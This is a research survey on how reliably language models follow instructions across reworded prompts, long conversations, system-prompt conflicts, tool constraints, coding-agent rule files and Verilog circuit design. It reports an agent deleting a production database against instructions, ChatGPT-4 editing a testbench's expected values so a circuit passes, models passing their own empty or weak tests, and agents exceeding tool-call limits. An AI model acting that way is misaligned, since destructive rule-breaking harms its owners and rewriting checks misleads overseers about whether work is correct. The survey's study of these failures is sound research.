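People rarely send exactly the same prompt twice. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, extended IFEval to test whether a model that follows one version of a request also follows close relatives of it. Each original prompt in their test, IFEval++, has nine variants:

- Three say the same thing in other words.
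- Three add a harmless extra request, such as a blank line between paragraphs, which the grading ignores.
- Three change a setting or the task, so that "at least 400 words" becomes "around 450 words".

A model with a score of reliable@10 on a group has passed the original and all nine variants. The table shows four of the 46 models, with the share of groups in which each passed every prompt of the kind named:

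| Model | Original only | With 3 rewordings | With 3 extra requests | With 3 changed settings or tasks | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 90.4% | 86.5% | 88.7% | 78.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 88.9% | 80.0% | 80.6% | 71.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6% | 48.4% | 41.0% | 37.8% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 58.0% | 41.4% | 33.3% | 34.2% | 22.2% |

Even GPT-5, the most reliable model, failed at least one prompt in more than a fifth of the groups. Gemma 3 27B rose from 17th among the open-weight models on the original prompts to 7th on all ten.

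Rewording alone caused the smallest drop. The other variants change what the model has to write, so some of them are harder, and a drop on those is weaker evidence of unreliability. But difficulty can't explain all the drops. In a preliminary experiment, Dong and colleagues took 48 prompts with a word limit and varied the limit in steps of ten. For Qwen3 8B, changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could turn many passes into failures, although any text that meets the first limit also meets the second.

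The table also mixes sensitivity to wording with ordinary variation between runs. If GPT-5 had received the original prompt four times, it would probably still have failed once in some groups. If each prompt had an independent 4.1% chance of failure, GPT-5 would have passed all four prompts in 85% of groups and all ten in 66%. It did better in both cases, so its failures cluster on certain requests. A tester would have to repeat each version several times to find out how much of the loss comes from wording.

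### Easy questions, sixteen times

Google DeepMind's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) does combine repetition with variation. It has 544 prompts in 136 families of four, each with one question and three close variants. Most people find the questions easy. One asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a photographed neon sign.

In *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, Faisal (2026) explains that a model earns credit for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on four attempts each, or 16 correct answers in total. DeepMind sampled each prompt six times, without web search or code. Under the estimator given earlier, one wrong answer in six lowers a prompt's pass^4 from 100% to 33%.

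OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first of 18 models, answering 97.8% of prompts correctly on one try and getting 92.4% of families right every time. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, puts GPT-6.2 Sol second and Google's Gemini 4 Neon third. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5%, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7% and the weakest model scored 18.6%. The weakest model reached nearly 99% when one success in repeated attempts was enough, so it could solve almost everything it failed.

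If Astra's errors had been spread evenly over all prompts, it would have given 16 correct answers in a row for about 70% of families (0.978<sup>16</sup>). It did so for 92.4%, so most of its errors fell in a few families, as with Agent B. With only 136 families, the margin of error on that score is about four or five points.

Models do worse on this test than they would in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models from early 2026 had failed it in four tries. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt at the original questions, but they were not tested over sixteen attempts.

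The exam also mainly tests skills other than following a specification. Rojas notes in an earlier article, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (2026), that 79 of the 136 families include an image and that errors in seeing accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Only 13 families test strict instructions about format or what to leave out. Extra reasoning helped much more on text and symbols than on images, so a user with purely textual specifications can probably expect better results than the headline score, at least from models that reason.

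### How consistent unattended work has to be

How reliable a model must be depends first on whether someone checks its output before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues note that coding assistants became popular despite imperfect reliability because programmers review what they write. With that review, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks can be a good assistant. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation*, the public site for the results, calls the same success rate unacceptable for automated customer service if the failures are unpredictable.

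Whether a model complies every time also depends on the number of runs. The second column below gives the success rate per run needed for a 95% chance that every run in a batch succeeds. The third gives the number of test runs, all successful, needed to establish that rate with 95% confidence.

| Runs in the batch | Success rate needed | Faultless test runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.5% | about 580 |
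| 100 | 99.95% | about 5,800 |
| 1,000 | 99.995% | about 58,000 |

Published tests fall far short of these numbers. The Princeton evaluation runs each task five times, and even five successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as 55%. A company that wants to have an agent do a particular job unsupervised will therefore have to test it on that job many times, with the variety of wording that real customers use.

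Most businesses don't need a faultless batch. If the shop owner publishes 100 descriptions a day and 1% are too long, she can tolerate the one truncated bullet. A lower success rate would also be acceptable if the model could flag doubtful outputs, since she could read only those. So far, models do this poorly. Dong and colleagues prompted two small models to rate how confident they were of following each prompt, and the ratings scored 0.55 and 0.52 at separating successes from failures, where 0.5 is guessing. A simple classifier that read the models' internal activity scored 0.76. In the Princeton evaluation, newer agents' average confidence was closer to their average success rate, but on GAIA their confidence was no better at separating the tasks they failed from the ones they completed.

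For actions that can't be undone, the target should be a limit on serious failures rather than a success rate. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a production database despite instructions not to. Their safety score is 1 minus the probability of a violation times its average severity, where 1 is the worst severity. An agent that does the worst possible thing in one task out of a hundred still scores 0.99. They therefore leave safety out of the overall average and treat it as a limit that an agent must meet whatever its other scores. In aviation, such limits depend on how serious the consequences of a failure would be, and the American regulator's target for catastrophic failures is one per billion flight hours.

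## Rules that must hold through a long conversation or task

Replit's coding assistant broke a standing rule when it deleted a production database against instructions. A standing rule applies to everything a model does until someone withdraws it, so it has to hold even for requests that its author never thought of. A word limit on one description, by contrast, matters only while the model writes that description.

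### How standing rules reach a model and how they fail

A model receives standing rules as text, in the same input as everything else. An application's developer can write them in a system prompt, a message that comes before the user's first one. A company can include a whole policy handbook, as in τ-bench, and a user can set a rule in passing ("from now on, answer in French"). Software projects often store their rules with the code, in a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. A coding agent adds this file to its prompt when a session starts and keeps it there until the task ends, as *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) describes.

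Having a rule in the prompt doesn't guarantee that the model follows it. Suppose the shop owner uses a model to answer customers on her website. Her rules can fail in at least four ways:

| Failure | Rule | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | Answers have at most 80 words | Writes 120 words after thirty messages |
| Overridden by a later request | Never offer a discount | Gives 10% off to a customer who asks |
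| Applied outside its scope | Describe products in three bullet points | Answers a complaint about an injury in three bullet points |
| Misread when two rules conflict | Reply in the customer's language; quote the warranty word for word | Presents its own German translation as the warranty |

A reminder might fix the first failure but would not help with the last. Most tests record only that a response broke a rule, so readers have to infer the cause from the test's design.

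### Fifty messages with the same rule

*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models forget rules over a long conversation. It uses 1,400 simulated conversations, each with 50 user messages, and a model judge checks every reply against the rules in force. The rules come from real chats and include "Don't use any pronouns" and "All responses must be snarky". The test excludes rules that models usually satisfy without being told, so a pass is good evidence that the rule had an effect.

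The test covered ten open-weight models and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which did best. The table shows how far accuracy fell between the first reply and the fiftieth.

| Rules in the conversation | Average fall | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One, from the start | 26% | at most 12% |
| Three, from the start | 38% | 25% |
| One at the start, two added later | 63% | 40% |
| Random additions and replacements | 27% | 9% |

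The 63% partly reflects the number of rules, because it compares a reply with one rule to a reply with three. But even once all three rules were in force, accuracy was lower than in the conversations that had three from the start. Rules therefore seem harder to keep when they arrive separately.

When a user replaced the old rule with a new one, accuracy returned to about its first-reply level, even after 40 messages. Models can evidently still follow a new rule late in a long conversation, but they have trouble with rules that have been in force for a while. Accuracy often fell faster after a replacement than it had at the beginning.

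The test may exaggerate how much models forget, because when a conversation outgrew the amount of text a model can take in, the software dropped the oldest part, which could include the message with the rule. The last row of the table avoids this problem, since every active rule there was at most 15 messages old, and accuracy still fell by 27%. The judge probably didn't cause this drop. It wrongly failed 11.5% of compliant answers in a check, but it was given only the answer and the rule, so a longer conversation couldn't make it stricter.

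### Conversations that end after three failures

Jia, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *One Battle After Another*, let the length of the conversation depend on the model. In their test, EvolIF, each topic has its own constraints. The simulated user adds, changes and removes constraints, moves to another topic and sometimes comes back to an old one. The conversation ends when the model fails three messages in a row. These are four of the ten models:

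| Model | Messages before the end | Fully compliant replies | Longest run of compliant replies | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 14.1 | 8.8 | 29% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 16.4 | 11.4 | 7.2 | 28% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 11.8 | 7.2 | 4.8 | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8.1 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 19% |

Recovery here means that a failed reply is followed by one that complies. It differs from recovery after feedback because the user's messages are scripted and nobody tells the model it failed.

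GPT-5 complied in 73% of all its replies, but in only 29% of those that followed a failure. If its failures were independent, each with a probability *q* of 0.27, the expected number of messages before three failures in a row would be

(1/*q*³ − 1) / (1 − *q*) ≈ 68.

The actual average was 19. Failures therefore come in streaks, perhaps because a constraint the model breaks once usually still applies in the next message. A first broken rule is a good reason for a user to step in at once.

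Jia and colleagues also report the average share of compliant replies per conversation, which is 66.4% for GPT-5. This measure understates how well models do because every conversation ends with three failures. A 19-message conversation can score at most 84%, and an 8-message one at most 63%.

They found that conversations dropped out fastest around messages 4–5 and 11–12, and interpret these points as limits on the complexity models can handle. The first drop has a simpler explanation. No conversation can end before the third message, so the conversations of models that fail from the start all end at about the same time.

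### Why COMPLEXIF found no effect of length

Xu and colleagues found no such decline in COMPLEXIF. In conversations of four to ten user messages, models met the same share of constraints regardless of length, and they kept constraints from the opening message as often as recent ones. Xu and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies in meeting several constraints at once, and note that models may behave differently in much longer conversations.

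The difference in length can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy in SEQUOR had already fallen noticeably within ten messages of a new rule, which is why replacing the rule raised it again. SEQUOR's accuracy also fell with a single rule, so accumulating constraints can't be the whole explanation either. Accumulation probably matters more in EvolIF, where constraints and topics change as the conversation grows, so the effect of length can't be separated from the effects of those changes. COMPLEXIF varies length and number of constraints independently, which makes it the better test of length within its range.

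Scoring every reply instead of only the last shouldn't create a decline by itself, since both methods allow the tenth reply to be compared with the first. But the methods also differ in whose earlier replies the model reads. In SEQUOR and EvolIF, a model reads its own, and one that broke a rule may act as a bad example for the next. In COMPLEXIF, the earlier replies come from a strong model, and only tasks such a model could solve were kept, which would remove many of the cases where length does harm. These two features seem the most likely reasons for COMPLEXIF's flat result, though nobody has tested this by rerunning it with each model's own replies.

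Older evidence suggests that part of the difficulty is finding the rules. *MMMT-IF* (Epstein, Yao and colleagues, 2024) scattered instructions about answer format through long conversations about images. Three leading models of the time followed 81% of instructions at the first message and 64% at the twentieth. Repeating all the instructions at the end of the input raised the score by 22.3 points on average.

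### The same specification in pieces

People often give a specification over several messages because they work out what they want as they go. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how this affects performance by splitting 600 complete instructions into pieces. One original instruction says that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and that 2 melt every 15 minutes, and asks how long he needs to have 60. In the split version, the first message asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready, and later messages give the rate, the target and the melting. A model that answers before it has all the pieces has to make up the missing details.

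Fifteen models attempted each task ten times in three forms: the original instruction, the pieces as a list in one message, and the pieces spread over a conversation. These are the scores of GPT-4.1, out of 100:

| Task | Original | Pieces in one message | Pieces over a conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Commands for software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
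| Captions for tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| School mathematics | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summaries with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across all models and tasks, scores fell by an average of 39% when models received the instructions in pieces over a conversation. When all the pieces came in one message, models kept 95.1% of their original score, so the rewording explains very little of the loss. The conversations even had an advantage, because they often gave the model several attempts and ended as soon as one was correct.

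Most of the loss was in reliability. For each instruction, Laban and colleagues compared a model's good runs (the 90th percentile of its scores) with its bad ones (the 10th percentile). In conversations, the good runs scored 16% lower and the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. Models could often still do the task, but they tended to propose a full solution too early, fill gaps with assumptions, and then build on their own wrong answer. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others.

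Restating the requirements helped only partly. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1 in ordinary conversations, 65.3 when each message repeated everything so far, and 76.6 when a final message restated it all. It scored 90.9 when given the same list in a new conversation. If a conversation has gone wrong, copying the requirements into a new one will probably work better than repeating them in the old one.

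Newer models still show the drop. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, reran the experiment on five models and found these differences between the original instruction and the conversation:

| Model | Points lost, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4o | 19.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.4 |

The 39% is a relative loss, so it can't be compared directly with these figures, which are in points. GPT-4o lost about 28 points in the original experiment and 19 in this one, so part of the apparent improvement comes from the different set-up. Within the new experiment, GPT-5.6 Luna lost about 30% less than GPT-4o, which suggests real but modest progress.

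Li and colleagues also tested whether a model's own earlier replies contribute to the loss. They took finished conversations, replaced every reply before the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write the last one again. The average score rose by only 2.7 points. For DeepSeek V3.2 it fell by 14.9, so the other four models gained about 7 points on average, compared with an average loss of 18. The effect also depended on the task, with scores rising by 22.3 points on commands for software tools but falling by 13.3 on code, where an earlier draft is presumably worth keeping. A model's own replies are thus a cause of the loss for most of these models, but probably not the main one. They are therefore also a less certain explanation for the difference between SEQUOR and COMPLEXIF.

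Training may fix this weakness. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that five models closed most of the gap after being trained to imitate their own answers from when they had the complete instructions. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that a gap remained with every method of retrieving documents for the models, and that Llama 3.3 70B lost its entire 5.1-point lead over a Gemma model once the information came in pieces.

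### When the user contradicts the system prompt

A customer who asks the shop's assistant for a discount is asking it to break the owner's rule. Developers generally intend the system prompt to take priority, since otherwise a business couldn't rely on any rule that its customers dislike. IHEval was an early test of this. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) describes it as covering priority among system messages, user messages, conversation history and tool output.

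*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), a more recent test from the AI security company HiddenLayer, contains 499 scenarios in which a user's request conflicts with the system prompt. Some requests openly ask for what the system prompt forbids. Others only make a violation more likely, such as a request for "a couple of examples" when the word "example" is forbidden. Across 32 model configurations, the models followed the system prompt's rule in 84.6% of cases on average. GPT-5.4 followed it in 98.3%, Claude Opus 4.6 in 93.1% and Qwen3 235B in 60.4%.

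Compliance varied widely with the kind of rule. Models stayed within limits on topics and opinions 93.8% of the time. They followed a ban on one specific tool 89.5% of the time, but a ban on all tools only 53.2%.

The rule's wording also affected how often models kept it. On a shared set of scenarios, models kept a plainly stated rule in 78.3% of cases. Adding clauses that told the model to ignore attempts to override the rule raised this to 93.2%. A third version also prescribed the exact refusal to give, and the rate dropped to 85.0%. DeepSeek V3.1 fell from 88.6% to 41.1%. To pass under the third version, a model had to both keep the rule and recite the refusal, so the drop doesn't show that the longer prompt weakened the original rule. A developer who only needs the rule kept has little reason to prescribe the refusal's wording.

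McCauley and colleagues also gave the models harmless requests under the same rules, and the models succeeded on 96.6% of them. A model that applied rules far outside their scope would fail many of these requests, for example by refusing to discuss a permitted topic. At least for simple rules, models therefore seem to apply rules too broadly much less often than they give in to the user. SEQUOR provides little evidence on this, since it doesn't check whether a model keeps obeying a rule that the user has replaced.

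*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight open models and found that some favoured the system prompt, some favoured the user, and others favoured neither. Llama 3.1 8B usually obeyed the user, but the researchers could predict from its internal activity which of the two it would obey. They raised its compliance with the system prompt from 13.2% to 53.0% by altering that activity, though on only four kinds of conflict.

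All these scenarios have a single user message. They show whether a rule survives one challenge, and a persistent customer can make several.

### Rules about using tools

An agent's rules often apply to how it works as well as to what it delivers. *CCTU* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests both kinds of rule with 200 tasks that require looking things up with software tools. Each task has about seven types of constraint, such as a maximum number of tool calls, an order in which to use tools, or facts that the final answer must include. A program checks every step and, if the model breaks a rule, describes the violation and prompts the model to revise.

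Ye and colleagues report two rates. The strict one counts a task only if the model solved it without ever breaking a rule. The lenient one also counts tasks in which the model broke a rule and then corrected itself.

| Model, with reasoning on | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 18.2% | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 16.5% | 22.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 34.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.5% | 19.3% |
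| Kimi K2.5 | 7.7% | 21.3% |

None of the nine models reached 20% under the strict rule. GPT-5.2 broke fewer rules, but Claude Opus 4.6 corrected a larger share of its violations (65%). OpenAI's o3 corrected only 19%. The strict rate is the relevant one when a forbidden step, such as deleting a file, causes immediate harm, because any correction comes too late.

The strict rate depends on ability as well as obedience, since a model that follows every rule still fails if it gets the answer wrong, and these tasks are hard. The violation rate measures obedience more directly. Every model broke at least one rule in more than half of its runs, and DeepSeek V3.2 did so in 87%. Limits on the number of tool calls were among the rules broken most often. Ye and colleagues suspect that models learn to keep trying because training rewards them for reaching the answer by trial and error. Reasoning could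 make this worse. With reasoning on, GPT-5.1 kept to limits on particular tools more often but also exceeded the overall limit more often.

### Instruction files for coding agents

Human programmers learn a project's conventions when colleagues review their work. Coding agents often start without that history, so projects write the conventions down in AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, according to *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026). *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) points out that nothing in these files confirms that an agent has followed them, so a missed rule can easily go unnoticed.

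*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) checked agents' actual work against such files. The researchers collected 6,541 commits (saved sets of changes) that three widely used coding agents made in 268 public repositories. From the instruction files, they extracted 6,552 explicit instructions whose effects should be visible, such as a required format. They could write programs to check 62.9% of these, and 2,053 instructions applied to at least some of the commits.

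Average compliance was 59.8%, but agents followed most instructions either always or never. Compliance also differed by agent and by type of instruction. This pattern is better for a maintainer than 60% compliance on every instruction would be, because a rule that agents never follow is easy to identify after a few commits.

It is less clear how much of the 59.8% is due to the files. Agents may follow some rules only because they would have worked that way anyway, and Canaverde and colleagues took care to exclude such rules. Some of the rules that agents never followed may be out of date, or the programs that check them may be wrong, since language models helped write the programs and people checked only a sample. More than two-thirds of the extracted instructions received no verdict. Running the same agents on the same tasks with and without the file would show what the file contributes.

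## From written specification to working circuit

It is much easier to agree on whether a digital circuit meets its specification than on whether a coding agent followed a line in its instruction file. For any series of inputs, the circuit's outputs either match the specification or don't.

Engineers describe circuits in hardware description languages, such as Verilog. A Verilog file looks like a computer program, but it describes parts that work at the same time, usually in step with a clock signal. Simulation runs the description on a computer to show how the circuit would behave. A testbench is code that feeds inputs to the simulated circuit and compares its outputs with the correct ones. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) adds that a useful testbench also records how much of the design it has exercised. Synthesis then turns the description into a network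 of logic gates that a factory can make. Simulators accept some code that synthesis can't handle, so a design can pass simulation and still be impossible to build.

A simple example is the 8-bit shift register, which holds the last eight bits it received. On each tick of the clock, it moves its bits one place to the left and takes in a new one on the right.

### Eight small circuits and four chatbots

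In April and May 2023, Blocklove and colleagues asked four chatbots to design a shift register from a short list of inputs and outputs. Google's Bard and the open-source HuggingChat failed even after five regenerations. Bard's last attempt took in eight bits at a time instead of one, and HuggingChat's turned into nonsense after the first few lines. Only ChatGPT-4 and ChatGPT-3.5 went on to the full experiment, which had eight designs at the level of an undergraduate course. Each model attempted every design three times, so each had 24 conversations, and all of them followed the same script:

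1. The model writes the circuit. If a person can see that it doesn't fit the specification, the model starts again from the same prompt, up to five times.
2. The model writes a testbench for its own circuit.
3. Software compiles and simulates the two together. If it reports no errors, the conversation has passed unaided.
4. If there are errors, the model receives the messages and a request for fixes. This is tool feedback.
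5. If the same kind of error appears three times, a person names the type of problem. If that fails, the person gives a more specific hint, and finally points out exactly where the error is and how to repair it.
6. The conversation fails if the last hint doesn't work, if a person has to write any Verilog, or if it exceeds 25 messages.

A person then checked each passing circuit against the original specification. *Chip-Chat* (Blocklove, Garg and colleagues, 2023), the first report of the experiment, lists the result of every conversation. The table below totals these results, and each row includes the passes from the rows above it.

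| Help allowed | ChatGPT-4 passed | Of these, compliant | ChatGPT-3.5 passed | Of these, compliant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Tool feedback | 10 | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Type of problem named | 18 | 16 | 8 | 2 |
| More specific hint | 18 | 16 | 10 | 3 |
| Exact fault and repair | 22 | 20 | 10 | 3 |

ChatGPT-4 produced one compliant circuit in 24 at first, ten with error messages alone, and 20 with a person's help. In eight conversations, the person only had to name the type of problem for the circuit to pass. Four others needed the exact repair and took 17 messages on average, compared with seven for those that needed only tool feedback.

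The results also varied by design. These are the numbers of compliant circuits in three attempts:

| Design | What it should do | ChatGPT-4 | ChatGPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift register | Hold the last eight bits | 3 | 1 |
| Sequence generator | Output eight given values in order | 3 | 0 |
| Sequence detector | Recognise eight given inputs in a row | 2 | 0 |
| ABRO | Signal when inputs A and B have both arrived | 2 | 1 |
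| Feedback shift register | Step through a series set by a fixed rule | 3 | 1 |
| Binary converter | Turn a 5-bit number into decimal digits | 3 | 0 |
| Traffic light | Change between three states on a timer | 3 | 0 |
| Dice roller | Roll a die with 4, 6, 8 or 20 sides | 1 | 0 |

Even with every kind of help, ChatGPT-4 complied on all three attempts for only five of the eight designs.

The single unaided pass probably understates how well ChatGPT-4 designed circuits, because a pass also required a working testbench. Blocklove and colleagues found that most of its circuits needed little or no change, while its tests often needed repair. But "unaided" is a generous label, because a person could reject a visibly wrong circuit and ask for another.

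The sample is also small, as the researchers acknowledge. One success in 24 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 20%, and three attempts at the same design are not fully independent. The person running the conversation also decided how to word each hint. These limitations don't cast doubt on the difference between the two models, because 20 compliant circuits against three is far too large a gap to be luck.

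### When a model writes its own test

Nine of the 32 passing conversations produced a circuit that didn't meet the specification. Seven of those came from ChatGPT-3.5, including both of its unaided passes. A pass meant only that the circuit passed a test the model had written itself, and any circuit would pass an empty test that just prints "success".

The two ChatGPT-4 designs that passed their tests without meeting the specification were both dice rollers. One rolled a 2 and then only 1s, whichever die the user selected. The other repeated a short series of numbers. A test that checks only whether each result is a number on the die would pass both. The specification called for something like randomness, and testing for that requires examining many rolls together.

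ChatGPT-4 got its first shift register to pass simulation by changing the testbench's expected values to match the circuit's output, without changing the circuit. The original testbench fed in eight ones and expected the output 10000000, which was wrong, since a register full of ones reads 11111111. The simulated circuit gave 01111111, most likely because the testbench read the output just before the eighth bit went in. The testbench reported this and two other mismatches, then printed "All test cases passed!", a message it printed regardless of the results. ChatGPT-4 changed the expected values after receiving these messages, and the next simulation reported no errors.

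A person confirmed that the circuit was correct, so the edit did no harm. But copying a circuit's output into its test would make almost any circuit pass. If the register had shifted in the wrong direction, it would have given 11111110, and copying that value into the test would also have removed the error message. Tool feedback shows that the circuit and the test don't match, but somebody has to check the specification to decide which is wrong.

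The researchers also put ChatGPT-4's first attempt at each design on a manufactured chip, and every circuit behaved as it had in simulation. This is good evidence that the simulations were accurate, but not that the circuits met their specifications. Two of the eight conversations in that set had failed, and its dice roller was the one that kept rolling 1s.

The quality of the tests influenced what came next. According to *Large Language Models (LLMs) for Electronic Design Automation (EDA)* (2025), the tests covered too little of the circuits' behaviour, so AutoChip, an automated successor, requires the user to supply a good testbench. (The same survey puts the share of ChatGPT-4's conversations that needed no human feedback at half. The published results show ten out of 24.)

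### A processor in 125 messages

*Chip-Chat* also describes a much larger project, in which an experienced hardware engineer and ChatGPT-4 designed an 8-bit microprocessor. ChatGPT-4 wrote all of the processor's Verilog and most of its specification. The engineer handled the checking and wrote the tests, to avoid circuits that passed the tests without meeting the specification.

The engineer sent the model 125 messages and restarted its answers 65 times. A restart discards the answer and generates another from the same message, which keeps the conversation short but gives the model no information about what was wrong. The hardest request was for the list of connections to the control unit, the part that directs the rest of the processor. It took ten restarts, and the eleventh answer still lacked some connections, which later messages added.

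Restarts fell from 57 in the first eight topics to eight in the remaining eleven. Blocklove and colleagues link this to the engineer's growing experience. The later topics were also mostly repairs and small updates, which may have been easier.

The specification also changed during the project. One instruction let a program skip forward by two places, but simulation showed that a useful jump needed three, so the engineer and the model revised the design. The project is therefore weak evidence of how well a model follows a specification fixed in advance. It does show that ChatGPT-4 could write every line of code for a small working processor if an expert divided up the work, chose among its answers and found the faults.

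### VerilogEval and RTLLM in 2026

Two public problem sets have since become standard. VerilogEval has 156 short exercises from a Verilog teaching site, and RTLLM has about 50 somewhat larger designs, such as clock dividers and pipelines. Both come with testbenches, so the model being tested no longer writes its own.

In August 2026, Yin, Haputhanthri and colleagues reported in *LLM-based Hardware Development with Hierarchical IRs and End-to-End Multi-Agent Workflow* that GPT-5 alone solved 146 of the 156 VerilogEval exercises within five tries. Seven of its ten failures were on exercises that were themselves faulty, for example because the reference solution behaved incorrectly. Without those seven, it solved 146 of 149. They also used GPT-5 to run MAGE, an automated system that writes its own tests. MAGE also solved 146, so the self-written tests brought no gain on these exercises. When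 a circuit fails a test, MAGE uses a model to decide whether to trust the circuit or the test. Yin and colleagues point out that this model may weaken a correct test until a faulty circuit passes.

The broadest comparison is by Fu, Karri and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis-in-the-Loop Evaluation of LLMs for RTL Generation*. In February and March 2026, they had 32 models attempt 202 tasks from the two sets five times each. A design had to be valid Verilog, survive synthesis and pass its testbench. Designs that failed any of these scored zero, and the others received a score for efficiency:

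cost = 0.5 × (area / reference area) + 0.5 × (delay / reference delay) + 0.1 × (extra warnings)

score = 100 / cost, up to a maximum of 100.

The reference is an expert's design for the same task. A circuit twice as large as the expert's but just as fast has a cost of 1.5 and scores 67, even if it fully complies with the specification. The score therefore combines compliance with design quality, so the share of tasks solved is the better measure of compliance alone. Both measures give more weight to complex tasks.

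| Model | Tasks solved within five attempts | Score, best of five | Score, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.5% | 85.1 | 78.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 84.5% | 81.3 | 77.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.4% | 78.0 | 74.3 |
| GPT-4o | 71.2% | 68.0 | 50.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 59.4% | 58.8 | 46.2 |
| GPT-5 | 48.2% | 50.5 | 35.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 49.3% | 46.6 | 24.5 |
| Mistral Nemo | 22.3% | 18.1 | 9.4 |

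(The scores leave out 26 tasks without a usable reference, which is how GPT-5's score can be higher than its share of tasks solved.)

Fu and colleagues sort the models into three tiers by their best-of-five score. Fourteen scored at least 66, 15 scored between 43 and 66, and three scored less than 43. All the open-weight models were in the lower two tiers.

Every model scored lower when only one attempt counted, with drops ranging from 3.7 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 22.1 for GPT-5 mini. GPT-4o is much further behind the leaders on a single attempt than on the best of five. The best-of-five score, like pass@k, is useful only to someone with a testbench that can identify the good circuit.

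Just 195 of 32,320 attempts failed only at synthesis, meaning the code was valid Verilog but couldn't be turned into gates. Some of these had testbench commands inside the circuit, such as an instruction to print a message, which has no equivalent in hardware.

### Why GPT-5 scored below GPT-4o

GPT-5 scored 17.5 points below GPT-4o, an older model, which is the oddest result in the table. Fu and colleagues take this as a sign that a new generation of models can be worse at circuit design until later training fixes the problem. That is possible, but the result is hard to reconcile with GPT-5's score of 146 out of 156 on VerilogEval, which supplied about three quarters of the 202 tasks. The extra weight on complex tasks could explain some of the difference.

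The scores by category suggest another cause. On tasks where a model must work out a circuit from a record of its signals, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini each scored 8 out of 100 and GPT-5 nano scored 0. All but one of the 29 other models scored at least 67. Such low scores from three related models look more like the result of a problem with the set-up than a lack of ability.

A limit on output length, like the one that lowered some scores in Vasileva's test, could have this effect. In *GateTruth*, Bhadra (2026) found such an effect when testing seven models on 60 design tasks. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, three models often reached the limit before finishing. With a limit of 16,384, one of the three solved 43 tasks instead of 28 and rose from fifth place to first. Other conditions also changed between the two runs, so the limit may not account for all of the improvement. There is no direct evidence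 that GPT-5 reached such a limit in the larger comparison, but its score there is still only weak evidence that it designs circuits worse than GPT-4o does.

### The choice of language

In *From Natural Language to Silicon*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much the hardware language matters on nearly the same 202 tasks. Each model wrote one design per task and could try to repair it up to twice after a failed simulation. In Verilog, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 88% of the tasks, GPT-5.4 passed 86% and Gemini 3 Flash passed 83%.

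The same specifications were much harder to meet in languages other than Verilog. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced 177 passing designs in Verilog, 132 in VHDL and 105 in Chisel, which builds circuits from a general programming language. When it wrote in C and a tool converted the code into a circuit, only 20 designs passed.

Much of the difference between the first three languages is probably due to the training data containing less code in the alternatives to Verilog. The failures in C have a different cause. The models wrote valid C and the tool nearly always converted it, but the resulting circuits did not have the connections the testbenches expected. Most of them failed before the testbenches could check their behavior.

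### Planting faults to check the tests

These pass rates are only as good as the testbenches behind them. Bhadra checked RTLLM's with mutation testing, which works in the opposite direction from an ordinary test. A program takes a correct circuit and makes one small change, such as reversing a comparison or removing a reset condition. It then runs the testbench on the damaged circuit. After many such changes, the share that the testbench caught is its kill rate:

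kill rate = planted faults caught / planted faults.

Bhadra set a floor of 95%, and 72% of the 46 RTLLM testbenches that could be checked fell below it. Three caught nothing, and two of these accepted a circuit with a main output inverted, so that it gave 0 where it should have given 1. Another design couldn't be included because its reference solution failed its own testbench.

A model can therefore pass an RTLLM task with a circuit that doesn't meet its specification, much as ChatGPT-3.5 passed its own tests in 2023. How often this happens is unknown. A model's mistakes may be cruder than the planted faults and easier to catch, and some planted changes may not change what the circuit does. Good tests are also hard to write, even with effort. Bhadra first certified all 60 testbenches in a new set of tasks, but only 46 still qualified after two corrections to the method.

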